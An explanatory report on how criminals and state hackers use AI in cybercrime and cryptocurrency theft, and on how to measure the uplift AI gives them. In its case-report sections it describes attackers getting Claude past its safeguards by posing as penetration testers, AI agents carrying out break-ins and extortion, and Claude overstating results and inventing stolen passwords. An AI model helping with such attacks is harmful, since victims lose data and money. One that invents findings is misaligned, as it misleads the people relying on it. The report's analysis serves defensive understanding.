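# AI in cryptocurrency theft and cybercrime: what has been observed and how to measure the uplift

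## How cybercrime and cryptocurrency theft work, and what uplift means

Cybercrime is crime that targets computers or uses them, such as breaking into a company's network, holding its files to ransom, emptying an account or persuading someone to send money. Cryptocurrency has become a favourite target. It is digital money that exists only as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in sync, and victims usually have no bank to ask for their money back. The attackers range from beginners on hacking forums to units of the North Korean state. Many now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write code and messages. Some use AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands and act on the results over many steps.

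It is harder to tell how much this has added to the harm. Cybercrime was already a big, well-organised business when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and only the harm added to that can be attributed to AI.

### The stages of an attack

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on protecting their computers, divided an attack into four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), well before language models were useful to hackers. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for weak points by scanning the target's systems or reading what its staff post on social media. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use one of those weak points, for instance by sending an employee a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker gains unauthorised access. The last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", covers everything the attacker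 does once inside. The attacker may explore, take over more accounts and move between machines before copying data, redirecting a payment or shutting down the target's operations.

Real attacks are less orderly than this sequence. A persistent attacker repeats the stages several times, and preparing to attack a single target can take months. Many other attackers don't select targets and instead send the same email to large numbers of people.

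The NCSC's model ends inside the victim's systems, but a thief must still cash out, which means turning stolen data or coins into money that is safe to spend. This can be the hard part. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground hacking forums, lists cashing out, administration and customer management as the "boring" work that a criminal business must automate to grow. A gang that cannot launder what it has already stolen gains very little from a tool that writes code twice as fast.

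### The trade in ready-made crime

Most attackers do not build their own tools. The NCSC distinguished "commodity" tools, which anyone can find on the internet and use fairly easily, from "bespoke" tools, which a specialist makes for a particular purpose. It observed that attackers of every skill level tend to try commodity tools first. Bespoke tools often become commodity tools, sometimes within days of their discovery.

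Hughes and colleagues trace how a market for cybercrime tools and services developed. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled people wrote their own programs and broke into networks largely for the sake of it. In the 1990s, many more newcomers ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. The tools were awkward to use and customers needed help, and sellers eventually found that they earned more by selling the tool and the help together as a service. From the 2000s on, different groups specialised in different steps, and some of the work went to badly paid employees with almost no technical skill. This arrangement is usually called cybercrime-as-a-service.

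The division of labour has gone a long way since then. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly review, describes brokers who sell entry to networks that somebody else has already broken into, and password-stealing malware that supplies those brokers and fraudsters alike. In ransomware, where the attacker locks or copies a victim's files and demands payment, Europol saw more than 120 active brands in 2025. Some run public affiliate programmes that let almost anyone sign up. The operator provides the malware, a website for leaking the data, help with the negotiation and a way to launder the ransom, and takes a cut. One of the largest, Qilin, leaves its affiliates 80 to 85% of the payment. Another, DragonForce, began in August 2025 to sell analysis of stolen data along with call scripts and draft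 letters for putting pressure on the victim. An investigator who came across such a letter might well credit it to a chatbot, and the criminal may simply have bought it. (Whether DragonForce used a chatbot to write it is another question, and one that Europol does not go into.)

Europol's account describes cybercrime in 2025, when AI was already available. The agency notes that some ransomware operators now add AI features to attract customers, though their business model is much older than these features.

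### Three ways to steal cryptocurrency

The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet is in effect a very long password, and anyone who has it can move the coins in the wallet. Many owners leave their coins with an exchange, a company that stores and trades them for customers and so controls a great many keys.

One way to steal cryptocurrency is to break into an exchange or a wallet and take the keys, or to take over the systems that approve transfers. Another is to exploit a flaw in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency by fixed rules. The thief doesn't need a key, only a situation the programmers did not foresee, in which the rules pay out to the wrong person. The third way is to deceive the owner. This is called social engineering, which means any deception that gets a person to give up access, information or money. Phishing is social engineering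 that uses messages. Europol describes "drainers", malware that tricks victims into connecting a wallet to a malicious smart contract and approving a transaction without understanding that it hands over everything. Criminals also sell drainers as a service.

The three forms differ enormously in size. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), from a company that tracks stolen cryptocurrency, counts 207 hacks and $972 million in losses for the first half of 2026. Smart contract exploits made up 125 of the hacks but only a small share of the losses. Break-ins to keys and infrastructure made up about 15% of the hacks and about 76% of the losses, an average of roughly $24 million each, compared with $1.3 million for all other hacks. If AI helped thieves carry out twice as many small contract exploits, the number of incidents would rise sharply but the total stolen would hardly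 change.

TRM excludes phishing, fraud and scams from these figures. Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, counted 158,000 compromises of personal wallets (Fortune, 2025). These categories also overlap, since a break-in at an exchange can easily begin with someone deceiving an employee.

Because the ledger is public, the size of a theft is often the first thing anyone learns about it. The ledger records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of each transfer, so investigators can follow the coins from one address to the next. It doesn't record names or what happened on the thief's or victim's computer. After thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the FBI could publish a list of the addresses holding the money, as Greig reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). But the clue about an engineer's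 compromised laptop came from Binance's own investigation, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

Smart contract exploits are a partial exception. The blockchain records the thief's instructions to the contract as well as the payment, so an expert can later work out exactly how the contract failed. But the record doesn't show how the thief found the flaw, which could have been through weeks of reading the code, a tip from an accomplice, or an AI agent.

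Attribution normally means finding out who carried out an attack, but in this field it also means finding out what part AI played. Evidence of AI's role has to come from outside the ledger, such as from seized or compromised machines or from provider logs, which are an AI company's records of what users asked its models to do and what the models did.

### Was AI used, did it do the work, and did it matter?

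Two thefts in April 2026, a little over two weeks apart, took almost $600 million. The hackers "appear to have used artificial intelligence to select targets and design exploits", according to TRM Labs as cited in Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). The article gives a leap in sophistication as the reason for this view. Readers could infer three claims from this, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI was involved, that it did the difficult part of the work, and that the thefts would not have succeeded without it.

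Whether the attackers used AI is the easiest question to settle in principle, since investigators can do so with a log or a recovered file. An attack's sophistication is poor evidence of AI use, because more time, more money or one talented recruit would also produce it, and the suspects in this case work for a state. TRM Labs' half-year review in July attributed the same two thefts to state-directed attacks on infrastructure and did not mention AI.

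Attacks vary in how much of the work AI does. In an AI-assisted attack, people carry out the steps and AI helps with some of them, such as by translating a message or fixing a bug. In an AI-driven attack, an AI agent carries out most of the steps while people choose the targets and review the results. Many attacks fall in between, and AI's share of the work can vary between stages of a single operation. For example, Europol reports fraud centres where voice bots make the first calls in bulk and pass promising victims on to human operators.

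Hughes and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for the criminal economy as a whole. In what they call "vibercrime", coding assistants speed up some tasks and let more beginners in, but the business stays much the same. In the "stand-alone complex", agents take over most of what criminal service providers now do, and one person can run a "crime-gang-in-a-box". They thought, based on evidence from the forums, that even the vibercrime scenario might overstate the disruption so far. However, they studied only the ordinary criminal underground, not state hackers or serious organised crime.

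The third question, whether AI changed the outcome, can't be answered from the other two. Suppose an experienced crew has an AI agent carry out a break-in that the crew would otherwise have done by hand the same week. AI does nearly all the work, but the victim loses exactly what they would have lost anyway. In another case, a fraudster with poor English has a chatbot polish one email, and the polish is what convinces an accountant to pay. AI does perhaps a minute's work, but the fraud would have failed without it. Much of the use that Hughes and colleagues found was by people who could already code and asked a model for things they used to look up. That is a clear yes to the first question but very little evidence on the third.

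### Uplift as a number

Only the third question is about uplift, which is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The result without AI is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it in a single attack that used AI, because the attack happened only once.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that a paper from the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK government's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over an earlier one. They also point out that the word suggests a benefit to the user, although a tool's effect can be zero or negative. A hacker who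 trusts faulty code, or spends an afternoon arguing with a model that refuses to help, may end up worse off, so uplift should be allowed to be negative.

Suppose a certain type of attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts without AI and in 15% with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference (15 − 10) and 1.5 times as a ratio (15 ÷ 10). Both are correct, but they can give quite different impressions. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% is also 1.5 times, but it means one extra success in every 2,000 attempts instead of one in every 20.

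Now let these attackers make 1,000 attempts, all with AI. About 150 succeed. An investigator who finds traces of AI in every one might report 150 AI-enabled crimes, but about 100 of them would have come off without it, so the true addition is 50. Nor is there any way to say which 50. Uplift is a fact about groups of attempts, which is why measuring it takes a comparison group. (The success rate is also just one factor in the total harm, along with the number of attackers, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim.)

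The cleanest way to get a comparison group is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. RAND ran one with 157 participants for the UK's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as both completion rates and speed. On the easiest of three practice attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI. These estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for them. The speed figure also covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker participants finish, it compares groups of different ability.

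### Compared with what?

A criminal without AI can still use search engines, bought or rented tools, accomplices and advice from forums. Suppose the 10% success rate in the example is for someone with only a search engine, and the same person would succeed 14% of the time with a rented toolkit. If the toolkit is the baseline, the same AI, with its 15% success rate, gives an uplift of only 1 percentage point, or a factor of 1.07.

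Researchers have not agreed on which comparison to use in uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biology to law. Some studies gave the control group only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that any result is relative to the comparison chosen.

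This may partly explain why the evidence on beginners seems to conflict. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which had a control group without AI, novices had the larger estimated gains. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the pre-made scripts they already had. Both could be right, because a chatbot can greatly help someone starting from nothing but be of little interest to someone who can download a working script. However, the forum evidence is what people write about their tools, and nobody measured whether their attacks succeeded.

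The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made crime worse should compare with no AI. A company deciding whether to release a new model has reason to compare with what criminals can already get, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's monitoring. The second comparison will usually show a smaller uplift, and its baseline rises as freely available models improve. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Five successive models could each add one percentage point, and each developer could truthfully report a negligible uplift, while the attackers in the example went from 10% to 15%.

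## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies' logs are the most direct evidence of AI's part in an attack, but outsiders almost never see them. Instead, the companies publish case reports describing a few of the users they caught. Some of the most detailed reports come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers that writes code and runs it on the user's own computer, to run an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' files.

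Claude worked at nearly every stage of the attacks. It scanned for weak points, helped during live break-ins, sorted the stolen files and read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It then wrote each victim a ransom note with a demand of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic does not report how much the victims paid, so the total could be anywhere from nothing to several million dollars.

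The criminal had given the agent a standing file of preferred methods, which suggests that the criminal already had some of the expertise. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team. For this campaign, it claimed only that a person working by hand would have found such attacks harder and slower.

The same report also covers North Korean workers who get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and whose salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found that those using Claude appeared unable to do basic technical tasks, or even write a professional message, without it. If so, they would not have had these jobs without AI. But logs only record what people asked Claude to do, and a competent programmer who chose to hand everything to Claude would leave much the same record as someone who can't program at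 all. North Korea also ran these schemes before AI, using workers with long technical training, so the main effect of AI may have been to save the regime money on training rather than to make the schemes possible.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company had noticed in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The hackers were after secrets, not money, but the case was widely debated because it was the first time a provider had described an AI-driven attack by a state.

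A person entered a target, and a program the group had built split the attack into small technical tasks. It handed these to several copies of Claude, which ran standard hacking tools and reported back. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm staff testing a client's defences. They also approved the move from scouting the target to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

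From the pace, volume and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers went after roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. (The difference between a target and a victim gets lost easily. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.)

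The share of the work done by AI does not by itself measure uplift. Anthropic's Logan Graham came closer to measuring it in testimony to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham defined uplift by comparison with attempting the same thing without a model, and gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That estimate is consistent with Claude's share of the work only at the top of the range. If the operator did 10% of the work, the whole job was equivalent to the work of ten operators, but if the operator did 20%, it was equivalent to the work of five.

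Both numbers also leave out a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. The 80 to 90% therefore describes only the work done once the framework existed. How much this matters depends on how often the group could reuse the framework, which nobody outside the group knows.

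Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked what use the automation was if most of the attempted break-ins failed, and whether the hackers would have got into more places with traditional methods. That is the right question, but Anthropic's logs don't show how the hackers would have done without AI. If a human crew could have attempted only five of the 30 targets in the same weeks and would have breached one, then a handful of successes is a big improvement, despite the many failures. But if the crew would have picked the five easiest targets and breached four, the AI added very little.

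Critics also complained that the tools were ordinary. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out in CyberScoop and elsewhere that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Other researchers compared the AI with Metasploit, a kit of ready-made attacks that hackers have used for decades without becoming much more dangerous. Anthropic did not dispute the facts. Its report describes a toolkit of mostly open-source programs, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. But the company drew the opposite conclusion, that if common tools and a good organiser are enough, other groups can copy the method.

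Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody could yet tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling", according to CyberScoop. Hackers have long used automated tools to scan networks. If much of Claude's 80 to 90% of the work consisted of starting scanners and reading their output, the fair comparison is with a person running a good script, and the same work would have needed fewer than ten people.

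Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group was unconvinced for a different reason. He asked Ars Technica why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Part of the answer is that the attackers got nonsense too. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check everything. This admission counts in the report's favour because it reflects badly on Claude and weakens the headline claim.

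Anthropic has done least to answer the objection about evidence. Reports on break-ins normally list indicators of compromise. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains these as traces, such as particular tools or computers, that help other victims recognise the same attacker. Anthropic published none. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the paper "90% Flex 10% Value". The same article reports a harsher charge from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, meaning that they exaggerated the danger to get rules that suited them.

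Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps defenders but doesn't let anyone else check the story. LeCun's remark about motives doesn't show whether the story is true, because a company can also have an interest in a true claim. It seems reasonable to believe that Claude carried out most of the steps, as Anthropic is the only party that could watch it happen and gave a fairly unflattering account of how it went. The ten-person team is Anthropic's own estimate, and no outside evidence supports it.

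### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published technical indicators for several of them. The report also tries to address uplift directly, defining it as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without. It considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It gives no formulas for these, but the cases make their meaning fairly clear. Speed is the time from first access to theft. Scale is how many victims, or how much data, one operator can handle at once. Depth is how far an attacker can get into systems that would normally take a specialist to understand.

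Anthropic tracks a set of hackers as GTG-50014 and suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment to keep it private. The hackers worked separately, with their own tools. One used a developer's stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another took over 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep users logged in and let a thief in without a password, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The tokens belonged to more than 40 corporate tenants, each a company's own area within a shared cloud service. A third, a French speaker, collected 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for login details that developers had left inside.

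Anthropic observed that the operators often did not understand the systems they were in. They would set a general goal, such as finding customer data, and leave the agent to work out how each company stored it. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, then posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

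None of these numbers comes with a counterfactual. The tokens for the 40 tenants, for example, came from a dump of stored login sessions, not from 40 separate break-ins. The affiliate that took the sessions had broken into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Breaking into a shared supplier multiplies the victims whether or not AI is involved, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts.

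If a skilled person would have needed 24 hours for the three-hour takeover, the AI made it eight times as fast. Whether that speed made the attack more harmful depends on how soon the victim would have noticed the intruder. A victim who would have noticed after ten hours could have interrupted the slower attack but not the faster one. If the victim would have noticed only after a month, the thief gets the same data either way, but can spend the saved hours on the next victim. Anthropic did not measure how long the same affiliates' earlier work took. Its baseline is its investigators' judgement that, even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators. The investigators are well placed to make that judgement.

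### One hacktivist and some students

The strongest case for a large uplift may be a lone French-speaking hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, with a political rather than financial motive. In spring 2026 the hacker attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacker tracked 42 targets, and Anthropic counted at least 14 where the hacker gained internal access. The stolen data included party donor and member records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The campaign ran for a month on AI access keys stolen from other customers, which made the activity look like those customers' own.

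The hacktivist also built and published a search engine that let anyone look up members of the targeted movement by name in tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. This would ordinarily take a small team of programmers. It is easier to believe that the hacktivist could not have done this without AI than it is for ShinyHunters, because the hacktivist had no gang to help.

The hacktivist's 14 out of 42, compared with GTG-1002's handful out of 30, doesn't show progress, because an attacker's success depends at least as much on the target as on the tools. The Chinese group's targets included major technology companies and government agencies, while the hacktivist often got in through a flaw in an ordinary website.

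Another case does involve money, though the attacker mostly failed. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, had been breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. The actor then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with variations on a single method, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. AI plainly increased the scale of the actor's attacks, but none of the attempts to reach the model worked.

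Two other cases involved espionage. Russian-speaking hackers used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it when they did. A group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, ran a round-the-clock search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count combined organisations targeted in planning, scouting and live attacks.

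Anthropic summarizes these cases by saying that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but the cases only partly support this. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian case very likely involves a state intelligence operation, and ShinyHunters was an established criminal brand. The hacktivist is the closest of these attackers to an amateur relying on AI, but Anthropic says little about what that person could do without it.

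### Anthropic's own caveats

The company is more careful further down, where it says that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. As the first section explained, cashing out can be the hard part of a theft, and on this evidence agents had not taken it over.

Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm separately. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Ranking attacks by the share of work done by AI would therefore put some of the worst ones near the bottom.

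None of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, devices that nobody had updated, and phishing. The hacktivist did use Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, but defenders had seen that general kind of flaw before. Anthropic's view is that attacks now take less skill and labour while the possible payoff stays about the same, so attackers can profitably target victims who were previously not worth the effort. If this is right, AI's effect should appear more in a growing number of smaller victims than in the size of the largest thefts.

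Anthropic says that these are the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical ones. They show what is possible, but not how common it is. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking are a better, though still imperfect, starting point for estimating that.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google has an advantage over companies that only run a model because it sometimes sees the victim's side of an attack. Its Threat Intelligence Group draws on both Gemini, Google's own AI, and Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after a break-in.

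In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a widely used administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google had high confidence that AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code was tidy and over-explained, like a textbook example, and included a made-up severity score. Google did not believe its own model was involved.

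Those features are decent evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then had a chatbot write the script. Google adds that current models are good at spotting this kind of logic error, which makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't establish it. Google warned the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so the flaw may have done no harm.

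In a September 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, AI agents managed the scanning and fixed errors as they went, and the operation collected thousands of third-party credentials. Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more than the techniques, which were old. They also said they had not seen any attacker use a fully automatic process to find unknown flaws and exploit them against real targets. These findings agree well with what Anthropic reported the same month about different attackers, based partly on a different kind of evidence. In November 2026, the Google group published another report on the misuse of AI, covering both Gemini and other companies' tools.

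The agreement has limits. Many stolen logins are out of date or give no useful access, so the number of stolen credentials does not show how many accounts were emptied. The headline of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes a Google researcher. If that assumption is right, anyone trying to measure uplift will soon have no attackers without AI to compare with those who use it.

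OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic uses of AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) says the October 2025 edition showed attackers adding AI to the tools they already had. Russian-language groups, for instance, tried to improve password-stealing malware and programs for controlling a victim's computer remotely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, again found that attackers typically combine AI with older means such as websites and social media accounts. The financially motivated crime in that edition is largely romance scams and other frauds. Google similarly observed in May that malicious users, like other users, most often use models for research and troubleshooting.

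Attackers who use OpenAI's models may be less advanced, or the difference may come from what each company looks for, which product it sells to programmers, or which cases it chooses to write up. Nobody has applied one set of criteria to the logs of several providers, so there's no way to tell.

Microsoft provides a partial outside check on one of Anthropic's cases. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data from hotel guests through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic identified it as the method used by the Russian-speaking hackers in its own report. The case was espionage rather than crime for money, but Microsoft saw the attack and Anthropic saw the use of AI. GTG-1002 publicly lacked that kind of overlap.

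### The view from inside the logs

Case reports from AI companies are the most direct source on how criminals use AI. A provider can see the order of the steps, the time between them, the model's refusals and the results it made up. Forensic experts who later examine a victim's computers find only what the attack left behind, and an agent's commands can look like a person's.

But even with the logs, companies often can't tell what a request is for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or criminal depending on context. Companies are surest about users who do a lot through the model, because a long session reveals their purpose. A fraudster who needs only one paragraph translated is very hard to detect. Case reports will therefore overrepresent AI-driven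 attacks relative to small requests for help, which may be far more common.

The provider also can't see what the attacker does outside its own service. It has to learn what happened to the victim from the victim, from partners or from the attacker's own boasts. For example, Anthropic reports only that the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. These reports include the sums attackers demanded much more often than the sums victims paid.

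AI companies also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. Anthropic stated in its GTG-1002 report that it could see only the use of Claude, and OpenAI has found attackers who used several companies' models at different stages of their work. Open-weight models leave no provider logs. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state hacker would do better to build something in-house than to use Claude, and she suspected that GTG-1002 had wanted to be seen. Her suspicion is speculative, but other attackers also have reason to avoid monitored services. These reports cover only attackers who used a monitored service and were caught, so the most careful ones may be missing.

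The reports understate total AI use, since they miss an unknown amount of it, and overstate the effect of a typical use because they feature the most striking ones. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The reports generally end with the ban, but tracking a criminal group afterwards might help show how much the model had helped it. A banned group must carry on by hand, switch to another model or stop. If its thefts slowed down for months, that would be real evidence of uplift, while a return to full speed in a week would suggest that this particular model added little. Either result would compare the model with the next best tool, not with a world without AI.

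Finally, the companies choose what to publish. They have reasons to make the threat sound large, since they sell AI to defenders and want a say in regulation. They also have reasons to make their own safeguards sound good. Anthropic reported in September that it found no malicious hacking on its newest and strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credited Mythos's safeguards with greatly limiting what the model can do in an attack. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but attackers may also have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some of them. Only Anthropic has the logs that could show which explanation is right.

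## Counts of accounts banned for hacking

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic employees, is the main public count of what hackers use AI for. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated detectors and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts.

The researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail, so these are neither all the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking that year nor a random sample of them. They don't say how many they left out. Someone who asked for a single phishing email would probably be excluded, unlike someone who spent a week building malware. The researchers also treat each account as one "actor", so a person who opened a new account after a ban would count twice.

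### Turning logs into counts

To count what the accounts did, the researchers used ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real attacks. MITRE's *Get Started* explains that ATT&CK separates tactics, an attacker's reasons for doing something, from techniques, the ways of doing it. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and phishing is one of the techniques for it.

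Anthropic summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique, no matter how many times.

The telecoms company Verizon analysed 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same period for its yearly study of break-ins, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). According to the report, people counted as having "used" a technique include both those who had Claude write code for it and those who had Claude carry it out. A hacker who asks for a program that steals files can therefore be counted under data theft without having infected anyone.

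### Where in an attack AI helped

Guru and colleagues found that the most common uses were making malicious tools and keeping them hidden.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
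| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

Ten times as many accounts used AI to develop capabilities as used it to move through a network, and a few misclassified accounts could not explain a gap that wide. Among the users Anthropic caught and could describe, far more used Claude to prepare for an attack than to work deep inside a victim's systems.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move through a network, but this doesn't show that hackers who are inside a network rarely use AI. Many people who write malware never break into a company, so they have no network to move through. If only 100 of the 832 had ever got inside a network, those 54 would be more than half of them.

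The data collection figure is harder to classify. Guru and colleagues describe it as harvesting data from compromised systems. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, an analysis from the security firm Vectra, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) took it to mean collecting data from the attackers' own systems and counted it as preparation. Guru and colleagues know their own data better, but some of those accounts may only have asked for code that collects data, in which case the AI did help before the attack.

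The same problem affects the trend over the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a shift from getting into systems towards working inside them. Between the two half-years, searching for valid accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%. The rise in account searches could come from more requests for malware that lists accounts as easily as from more live break-ins. The full study calls the shift "subtle" and says the concentration on the early stages stayed stable all year.

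### Mostly well-known techniques

In Verizon's version of the data, the median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon wanted to know whether AI was opening up unusual methods, so it counted how many programs on MITRE's list of known malicious software already used each technique. Across 9,897 observations, the median was 55 programs. Under 2.5% of the observations involved techniques used by one known program or none.

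This can't show that nobody invented a new technique, because ATT&CK lists only known ones. Verizon acknowledges this limitation and uses "rare" to mean uncommon or difficult, not new.

The figure of 55 is still useful for judging what hackers could have done without AI. A hacker who can get hold of some of those programs gains less from having AI write another. A new program could still help, because security software is better at recognising programs it has seen before, and almost two thirds of the accounts were used to seek help disguising code. Verizon concludes that AI mainly automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The counts support the claim that the techniques are known, but they don't include timings or numbers of victims, so they can't show how much faster or larger the attacks became.

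### Logs from a hacking tool

Another set of logs comes from CAI, an open-source tool from the Spanish firm Alias Robotics that lets people run security tasks through many AI models from different companies. It sends the firm a record of every session unless the user turns this off. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, counted 230,935 sessions and 26 million prompts from 123 countries between March 2025 and May 2026. Automatic labels, which can overlap, marked 36.4% of the prompts as offensive, 20.1% as showing explicit attacker intent and 4.4% as defensive.

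Of the prompts with attacker intent, 45% were about exploiting weaknesses and 35% about scouting targets. Among Anthropic's banned users, by contrast, malware was the most common category. The difference is probably partly because people use CAI to test live systems and Claude for all kinds of programming. Where AI appears in an attack therefore depends a good deal on which tool's logs one reads.

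Many CAI users are doing nothing wrong. They include professional testers with a client's permission, people hunting bugs for rewards, and players of capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks where the player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. They type much the same things as criminals. Mayoral-Vilches treats the word "flag", which occurs 20.8 million times, as a sign of practice tasks, but programmers also call command options "flags". Known practice sites account for only about 0.7% of the web addresses he could classify.

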